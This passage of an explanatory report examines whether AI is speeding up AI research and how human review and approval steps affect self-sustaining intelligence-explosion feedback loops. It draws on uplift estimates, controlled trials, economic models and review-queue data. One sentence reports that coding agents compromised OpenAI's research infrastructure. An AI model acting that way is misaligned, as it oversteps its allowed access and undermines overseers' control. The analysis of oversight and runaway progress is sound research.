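The uplift barely changes because the eightfold increase in code is a fixed observation. If code is of little use alone, researchers will spend less time on it, so they must have coded far faster to produce eight times as much, which frees many hours for other work. If code can replace most other work, they will have moved nearly all their time to coding, so a smaller gain per hour explains the increase.

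Code quality is a bigger problem. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to a 4.4-fold one, and adjusting for unimportant code as well brings the uplift down to between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also write code they barely need because it has become easy or fun. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the first estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

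Research speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments also need chips. Kwa borrows a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the speed of research equals researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the acceleration was still "well short" of a lasting doubling, and that AI was helping with engineering more than with research judgement.

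Kwa's 1.77 is not directly comparable to METR's 1.9, because his figure is for the speed of research and METR's is for the improvement of models, which also depends on how much computing power goes into training them. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from a doubling in the rate of improvement and works out what that implies about the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

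Models improve because training runs get bigger and better methods achieve more with the same computing power. Since the growth of training runs had not sped up, Cotra reasons that methods must have been improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain. Finding better methods takes researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments has not changed, progress rises with the square root of researchers' work, so their work must have risen 4 to 9 times, the square of 2 to 3. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10, which she stresses is very uncertain.

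Her estimate is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but those polls were so informal that the agreement is weak support. Kwa's figures fit less well. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 implies that methods normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress. If so, with Kwa's uplift of 2.83, methods would improve about 1.7 times as fast and models only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Part of the gap may arise because Kwa's calculation uses code from the second quarter of the year and ignores all other kinds of help.

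Even so, both calculations imply that much of an individual's gain does not speed up the model's development. This would be true even if a company adopted every good finding the same day, because experiments would still need chips and training runs would not grow any faster.

### What controlled trials found

All these estimates infer the effect of AI without observing the same people working without it. Between February and June 2025, METR tried to measure the effect directly. It asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

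The result describes the AI tools of early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as a guide to the present. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). This time, tasks took the original developers 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

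METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have discouraged other developers from joining, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long a task took.

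The trials also differ from Anthropic's situation. The open-source developers worked on existing projects without the company's unreleased models, and the trials measured time per task. A laboratory can benefit from AI that runs experiments overnight even if its staff don't finish any single task faster.

Because trials have become so difficult, METR has also turned to surveys. From February to April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more *value* they produced. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR asked about value because speed alone can overstate AI's benefit. For example, someone who uses AI to build an elaborate progress chart may save days compared with building it by hand, but the chart adds little to the project.

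Even the answers about value may be too high. The sample was not representative, and about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's employees, who know about the earlier errors in self-reports, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The 12-times figure from Anthropic's Slack polls is the same kind of self-report, although those staff were using much newer models.

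### Why this is not a clean test of the indirect route

The November assessment describes a company where people stay in charge and AI still appears to speed up progress considerably, which is evidence against the view that a human step keeps AI's contribution small. But Anthropic's AI agents write code and run experiments, while a strictly advisory model would only answer questions and leave people to carry out its suggestions. In the learning-rate example, such a model could have proposed the new schedule, but a person would have had to program and run the twenty small tests.

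The history of Anthropic's code suggests that this difference matters. According to Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. While Claude could only suggest code, its help did not visibly raise output. However, the models also became far more capable over the same period, so the new way of working cannot explain the whole increase. Merged code also does not measure every benefit of advice, such as a suggestion to abandon a hopeless experiment.

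Anthropic tested its models' advice more directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken a poor next step, and asked the models what they would have done. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier. Because Anthropic chose only poor steps, the test does not show how often Claude would have talked someone out of a good one. It also does not show how much following the advice would have sped up the research.

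METR's estimate covers the whole company, so it cannot separate these contributions or show how the human step affected the pace of development. Nobody has observed a company with the same models, staff and chips as Anthropic where agents adopted findings without people. Progress there might have been faster, especially since human code review has become a bottleneck, or it might have been slower if the agents adopted bad findings.

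In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track several measures together, because none is sufficient alone. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether they still design experiments or mostly check agents' work. Trials could compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. To isolate the indirect route in its strict form, a laboratory would have to give some teams an assistant that can only answer questions and others the usual agents, then compare their research over several months. METR's second trial suggests that it would be hard to find volunteers for the group without agents.

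## Does a human step change whether improvement feeds on itself?

A company can double its pace of progress, as METR believes Anthropic has, and then stay at the new pace. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress keeps speeding up even without new hires or more chips. For that to happen, each generation of AI must speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows it down.

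In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce because they can do more of the work and do it faster. This workforce then builds still better systems, which enlarge it again. Four frictions work against the loop: easy ideas run out, experiments and training need chips and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take a long time whoever runs them. Training runs, for example, can last three months or more.

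A human step could add to the last two frictions. If only a person can judge a finding, judging it is a task that resists automation. If she takes two weeks to get to the finding, the process takes two weeks longer. These two effects are very different mathematically.

### Two loops that must add up to more than one

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its model from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. In the rule Kwa borrowed for the speed of research, the elasticity with respect to researcher uplift was 0.55, so 1 percent more uplift made research 0.55 percent faster.

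The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an AI system of a given capability. If new methods need only a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Two feedback loops connect current efficiency to how fast researchers find further improvements.

Research feeds back on itself even without AI. Past discoveries can make the next one easier by providing better tools, or harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the second effect has been stronger, and the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to past ones is well below one.

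The core feedback loop passes through AI. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model helps to find more improvements. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two links. Acceleration sustains itself when

self-feedback + (response of capability to efficiency × response of discovery to capability) > 1.

The threshold is one because the growth rate is the year's improvements divided by the efficiency already achieved. If efficiency is 1 percent higher and improvements also arrive 1 percent faster, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster, the growth rate rises. If they arrive less than 1 percent faster, efficiency still improves, but its growth rate falls.

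In an invented example, the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.3. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and each percent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the total is 1.1. If people adopt so little of the AI's work that its effect on discovery halves, the core loop falls to 0.4 and the total to 0.7, and the acceleration no longer sustains itself. The formula does not capture an approval step that holds up findings for two weeks and then passes them all, because none of the terms measures time.

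### Is the loop strong enough today?

To compare the rule with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three numbers whose product must exceed one.

The first number is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The second number is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and it is the least certain of the three. The third is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The estimate of 6.5 is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more computing power.

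The second number must therefore exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift by the end, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is a gain of about 9 percent per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). This is below the threshold, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift would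 give only about 6 percent per point.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is then 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

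An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points add more to research than the earlier ones did, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues similarly judge that AI research has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. But they cite the same calculation, so their judgement is not a second measurement.

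Some evidence suggests that extra AI work soon stops helping much. METR let agents spend increasing amounts on the NanoGPT speedrun described earlier. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human work kept bringing gains. If this holds for research in general, a laboratory that removed its human researchers would lose the contributors whose work keeps bringing gains as spending rises.

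### Delaying a finding and losing it

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences gives a laboratory's condition for self-amplification as

R = χa / σ > 1.

Here a is the gain in research productivity that one more unit of AI capability could bring, and χ is the transmitted fraction, the share of that gain that remains after testing, review and adoption. σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability advances. One unit of progress therefore raises later productivity by χa and lowers it by σ. If R is 1.5, a small extra advance leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next round, while if R is 0.9, its effects shrink each round.

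People can stay inside this loop without lowering χ as long as reviewers pass everything that would have helped. More staff or chips can make progress faster, but in the basic model they don't change R either, because they speed up the discovery and use of easy ideas equally.

Time enters through τ, the delay between an advance in AI capability and the faster research that follows. Let h be the yearly rate at which research gets harder, which is σ multiplied by the pace of progress. The growth rate λ of a small extra advance then satisfies

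λ + h = h × R × e^(−λτ).

When research is very fast, h is so large that the λ on its own at the left hardly matters. Dropping it and dividing by h leaves 1 = R × e^(−λτ), and therefore

λ = ln(R) / τ.

Suppose R is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the delay Burtsev assumes. The growth rate is then ln 1.5 / 0.5, or about 0.81 a year. After a year, or two cycles, an extra advance is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its original size. The table compares this with three hypothetical human steps.

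| Human step | χ | R | Length of cycle | Size of an extra advance after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 26 weeks | 2.25 times |
| Two-week approval that passes everything | 1 | 1.5 | 28 weeks | 2.12 times |
| Six-month approval that passes everything | 1 | 1.5 | 52 weeks | 1.5 times |
| Review that loses 40 percent of the gain but no time | 0.6 | 0.9 | 26 weeks | 0.81 times |

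The two-week approval lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent, from 0.81 to 0.75 a year, and leaves R unchanged. Even the six-month approval only halves the rate. The review that loses 40 percent of the gain ends the amplification because it lowers R below one, as any χ below two-thirds does in this example.

### How far does the example hold?

The 7 percent figure holds only when research is extremely fast. At a slower pace, the delay is a smaller share of the time an advance needs to take effect. For example, if h is 1 a year, research productivity without AI's help would fall to about 37 percent of its level within a year. Solving the full equation then gives a growth rate of 0.29 a year, which the two-week approval lowers by about 3 percent. For a six-month cycle and a fixed R above one, this approval can lower the growth rate by at most 7 percent.

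The approval step has a larger effect, however, if the rest of the cycle becomes shorter. If AI cut everything else to two weeks, the same two-week approval would double the cycle's length and, in the fast-research limit, halve the growth rate.

The 40 percent is the share of benefit lost, not the share of findings rejected. A reviewer could reject nine findings out of ten without lowering χ if those nine would have contributed nothing. Rejecting only the learning-rate schedule from the invented laboratory could do more damage if it was worth more than everything else reviewed that month. A reviewer who catches harmful changes might even raise the transmitted fraction, since a successor spoiled by a bad change passes on little.

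Burtsev also notes that χ may depend on how much work goes through the laboratory. Reviewers who can handle ten findings a week may let most of the benefit through until the agents produce a thousand a week. The delay and the loss are then no longer separate, because findings that wait too long become obsolete or are never reviewed.

AI can still speed up progress when R is below one. In Burtsev's simulation without feedback, progress reached a level standing for human-level AI after 24 years and one standing for superintelligence after 96. With feedback too weak for R ever to reach one, it reached the same levels after about 21 and 74 years. If R does rise above one, it may not stay there. In his model, research keeps getting harder as an approach nears its limit, and R eventually falls below one again unless a breakthrough opens up new possibilities.

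All these dates are illustrative. Burtsev chose the six-month delay because it seemed plausible, and nobody has yet measured a, χ or σ for a real laboratory. The distinction between delay and loss follows from the model's structure, but nobody knows whether any real review would take a company below the threshold.

### Steps that people never hand over

The time taken by one trip round the loop, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also limits the most extreme kind of growth. Many models of AI progress produce a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but the curve describes progress that speeds up without limit. Ord shows that when improvement comes in separate rounds, such a curve requires successive rounds to shorten towards zero length quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a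 finite time.

He illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed is infinite.

If every round must take at least two weeks because a person has to approve the result, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. The speed then never becomes infinite, which rules out the mathematical singularity. But it can still double 26 times a year, a factor of about 67 million, which is far more acceleration than anyone has observed. If each round also brought a larger improvement than the last, growth could even be faster than exponential.

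Work that only people may do imposes a different limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result, some of which AI can perform. Even if AI labour becomes unlimited, the remaining human tasks restrict total output. The highest possible output, relative to what the staff could achieve alone, is

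(share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−s)),

where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the measure that Kwa varied for code and other work. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about six times the staff's own output if half the tasks need people, and about 370 times if a tenth do.

If people kept that tenth forever, self-sustaining acceleration would eventually end in this model, though possibly only after enormous progress. This applies to human work that grows with the amount of research, such as reviewing every experiment. Requiring one signature before each large training run is closer to the fixed delay in Ord's model, because the number of signatures does not rise with the number of experiments.

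The share of tasks done by humans must therefore keep shrinking quickly enough. Each chip must also do more AI research work, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the newly automated tasks. Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must exceed one. The estimates are 3.45 for the shrinking of human tasks and 1.07 for work per chip, both with wide margins of error. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the simulations, and work per chip was the tighter limit in 80 percent.

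On these figures, tasks that AI cannot yet do are a smaller obstacle than the cost of running it. But Tadepalli infers the shrinking human share from the length of task that AI can complete in METR's tests, so the estimate doesn't account for whether companies let AI do the work. A company that reserved decisions for people after AI had learned to make them would have a larger human share than Tadepalli estimates.

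Earlier work mostly did not address this question. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Their argument assumes full automation, so it leaves open how much a remaining human step would matter.

### Could computing power stop the loop first?

Because experiments need chips, a shortage of computing power could end the acceleration even if people never delayed or rejected a finding. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that better software alone could produce runaway progress.

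In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. They collected wages, chip prices, staff numbers and estimated computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips became cheaper relative to staff, companies bought more computing power per employee. The size of that shift gives the elasticity of substitution between staff and chips. If the elasticity is above one, extra thinking can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below one, progress stalls without more of them.

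Whitfill and Wu's first calculation counted research computing power directly and gave 2.58, which means that thinking can replace computing power quite easily. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, such experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This calculation gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. The two results lead to opposite conclusions about whether acceleration can sustain itself, and Whitfill and Wu do not know which calculation is right.

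The data are too weak to decide, with only 27 observations. The assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training comes from a single news report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which is a serious problem for the second calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training, but they imply very different amounts of experimentation.

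People who doubt that chips will be decisive argue that researchers can choose their experiments better, run them with less compute, or learn more from small ones. Developers already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones. Chan and colleagues accept that this may improve but warn that researchers may learn little about the largest models from small experiments. This problem arose in the search that produced the Lion optimizer.

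The dispute affects even the more optimistic estimates. For progress to accelerate after full automation, the returns to research effort must exceed one, and Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If these held and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill also calculated that if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for only a third, the returns fall about threefold, to below one. To settle the matter, they propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

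If chips are the main limit, removing the human step would speed up progress very little. A person who cancelled a pointless experiment before it started could even speed things up by freeing chips for a better one. The supply of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in an extended model, though they expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software.

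### When laboratories learn from one another

Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools, so a finding adopted in one can speed up research in another. Burtsev shows that the whole field can pass the threshold even when no laboratory would pass it alone.

In a hypothetical field of three laboratories, each extra advance in one leads to a further advance of 0.7 in the same laboratory and 0.25 in each of the other two. Alone, each laboratory has an R of 0.7, so its gains die away. But if all three advance by one unit, each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the others in the next round, a total of 1.2, which puts the field as a whole above the threshold of 1.

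A strict review at one laboratory may not stop the amplification. Suppose the review removes 40 percent of the benefit that the laboratory gets from its own findings and from those of the other two. The figure for the field falls from 1.2 to about 1.07, so the amplification continues. It ends if all three laboratories adopt the same review, which lowers the figure to 0.72.

Burtsev's simulations show a similar effect of openness. In one scenario, three closely connected groups put in 20 percent less effort than three fairly closed laboratories, and each connected group was below the threshold on its own. The connected groups still went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while the closed laboratories took 6.1. Burtsev chose the strength of the connections for illustration, and nobody has measured how much real laboratories gain from one another's findings. If they gain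 a lot, the effect of a human step at one company depends partly on what its competitors do.

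## Which human steps hold the cycle back, and for how long?

The two-week approval in the earlier examples was an assumption. Real laboratories have several human steps, and only code review has well-documented times.

### The work that people still do

According to OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose the main research goals and which ideas and results to follow up. They also decide whether to scale up a system, halt work on it or release it. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks to sort the text its coding agents produced. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running things, to analysing and communicating the results. Between January and August 2026, the agents' output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it.

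A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so this share would be small even if agents did much of the planning. The share also doesn't measure how long people take to choose a question. A researcher may think about a question for months while working on something else.

Steering agents is a more frequent task. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents still needed help, especially with longer tasks. Among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. It does not report how long the agents waited for each intervention, though the wait can cause more delay than the intervention itself. If an agent stops in the evening with a question that takes a minute to answer, and nobody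 sees it until morning, the agent sits idle all night.

People also decide which projects get computing power and whether a large training run goes ahead. OpenAI does not say how long these decisions take, and no other developer appears to have published figures. A decision could take an hour in a weekly meeting or several weeks of argument.

In one long interruption, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Because this was a safety measure, it shows how long people can hold up training when they have a reason to, but it is weak evidence of how long routine approvals take.

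### Amdahl's law

A short human step can become the main obstacle once everything around it speeds up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In an invented development cycle of 100 days, research labour takes 60 days, training takes 30 and human decisions take 10. If AI makes the labour ten times as fast, p is 0.6 and s is 10, so the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. The table compares this with a cycle that has no human decisions, then repeats the comparison with training cut to five days.

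| Change to the cycle | Labour (days) | Training (days) | Human decisions (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Labour ten times as fast | 6 | 30 | 10 | 46 | 2.2 |
| The same, without human decisions | 6 | 30 | 0 | 36 | 2.8 |
| Fast labour and five-day training | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 4.8 |
| The same, without human decisions | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 9.1 |

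The human steps take ten days throughout, but their share of the cycle grows from 10 percent to 22 percent and then to 48 percent as the other steps get faster. Removing them makes the cycle 1.3 times as fast when training takes a month and 1.9 times as fast when it takes five days. If the human steps still take ten days, the cycle can never run at more than ten times its original speed, even with instant labour and instant training.

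When training is slower, human decisions take up a smaller share of the cycle. If a training run takes 90 days and labour is fast, the cycle lasts 106 days with human decisions and 96 days without them, a difference of about 10 percent.

The law assumes that the steps follow one another, but a team can choose its next questions while the current model trains. If six of the ten human days overlapped with the 30-day run, the cycle would shrink from 46 days to 40 without anyone deciding faster. A shorter run allows less overlap, since at most five days of human work can overlap with a five-day run. Some decisions cannot overlap, because nobody can judge a result before it exists, and a run that needs approval cannot start without it.

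### What agents miss without human judgement

Deleting the human days from the table assumes that the remaining days would be just as productive. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far agents get when nobody steers the research. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the input data of a model for tables has changed in character.

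For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors graded one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The only such error was a bug in the software that ran the agents, which the team fixed. The team also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

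The agents' research judgement was much weaker. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too early. An AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

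In the persona project, a short conversation with the original authors after five hours might have saved most of the week. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, but it illustrates how a human step can lead to a useful finding sooner. Grading the finished work in depth took days, much longer than such a conversation would have taken, and this is one reason the study covers only two papers.

Two papers cannot represent AI research as a whole. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A second test on the question about tables used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. It produced nearly all the same failures, although that agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. The team plans to test stronger models, so these results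 may not hold for long.

It is also unclear how much of a company's progress depends on this kind of research. Agents do far better when a program can score their work, as in the searches that produced Lion and AlphaEvolve's tiling rule. The test did not cover choosing a research question, because the original authors supplied the questions.

### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied ordinary software development on a much larger scale, using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers from the same year might already have been using AI privately.

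Tools that complete code as a person types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. The figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves, so the fairest comparison is with the 140 percent increase in commits.

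Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. If people's effort stays the same, their fitted values give

G_next = (0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where G is how many times more the earlier stage produces. Code completion raised the number of lines changed 3.28-fold. The formula then predicts 1.54 times as many changed files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Four stages later it predicts 1.09 times as many releases, compared with a measured 1.10. The close match is no independent test, since Demirer and colleagues chose the values to fit these data. The formula also has a ceiling. Even with unlimited code, the next stage could produce only 1.59 times as much as before.

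This study did not time the reviewers, so the human bottleneck is an inference from the pattern. Developers may also have had little reason to release more often. The limit can also change. Agents increased the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting review, by more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that newer tools help directly with later stages, moving the bottleneck closer to the final product.

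A release is loosely comparable to a finding that reaches a training run at an AI laboratory, because people have to select, combine and approve the work in both cases. Counting output can also mislead. After agents became common, more new apps appeared on several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

### When findings arrive faster than people can read them

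The delay stays at ten days only if reviewers keep up. Suppose agents produce ten findings a week and reviewers can handle three. The backlog grows by seven a week and reaches 70 after ten weeks. A new finding at the back of the queue would then wait about 23 weeks, and later findings would wait even longer.

Reviewers will leave some findings unread, which lowers the transmitted fraction, the share of AI's potential help that survives review. How far it falls depends on which findings they read. Suppose the week's ten findings are worth 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points, for a total of 100. Reviewers who pick three at random pass on 30 percent of the value on average, while those who read the best three pass on 80 percent. In Burtsev's example, amplification needed a transmitted fraction above two-thirds, so it would continue at 80 percent and end at 30 percent.

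Progress can be faster even when reviewers pass along a smaller fraction of the points. If the agents had previously produced three findings a week worth 10 points each, reviewers would have passed along all 30 points. Now they pass along 80 points out of 100.

But someone must recognise the best findings before reading them properly. If the reviewers' ranking misses only the top one, the three they read are worth 35 points, barely more than a random choice. Letting AI do the ranking may not solve this yet. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the AI reviewer found serious flaws but gave them no more weight than the many minor ones it listed. The test also included no good papers, so it cannot show whether the AI would have recognised one.

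He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, observed a real queue at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer completed. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after the developer adopted AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months.

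By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. They are more confident that output rose than about the exact amount, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers commented on about 39 percent of pull requests before the change and 21 percent afterwards, while they continued to approve about half without comment.

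He and colleagues also measured the time from a developer's first saved change to completion, which includes time spent writing the code. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all changes, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed careful human review. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

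Earlier data suggest the same. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by the vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more pull requests and their review times rose by 91 percent.

If AI laboratories have similar queues, a careful code review delays a change by days at most. A three-day delay adds little to a month of training, but it matters more between small experiments, since an agent such as autoresearch could run about 300 of them in three nights. Code review is also only one step in applying a finding. Deciding whether a small-scale result will hold in a much larger model may take far longer, and nobody has published comparable times for that step.

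### Can people make the cycle faster?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argue for building AI that does research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They expect this to be faster and safer than pursuing AI that improves itself without them.

Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration would speed up research because people and AI are currently good at different things, and AI is not yet mature enough to run the whole process. Researchers took many wrong turns on the way to past advances, which often needed new data and new methods together, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures made the AlexNet image classifier possible. Weston and Foerster believe that a good AI collaborator would help people find the next such combination sooner, so they want developers to measure and train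 collaboration as a skill, as developers already do with coding.

On safety, they argue that people who take part at every stage have more chances to steer the research and notice problems. A system working alone might pursue a badly specified goal efficiently.

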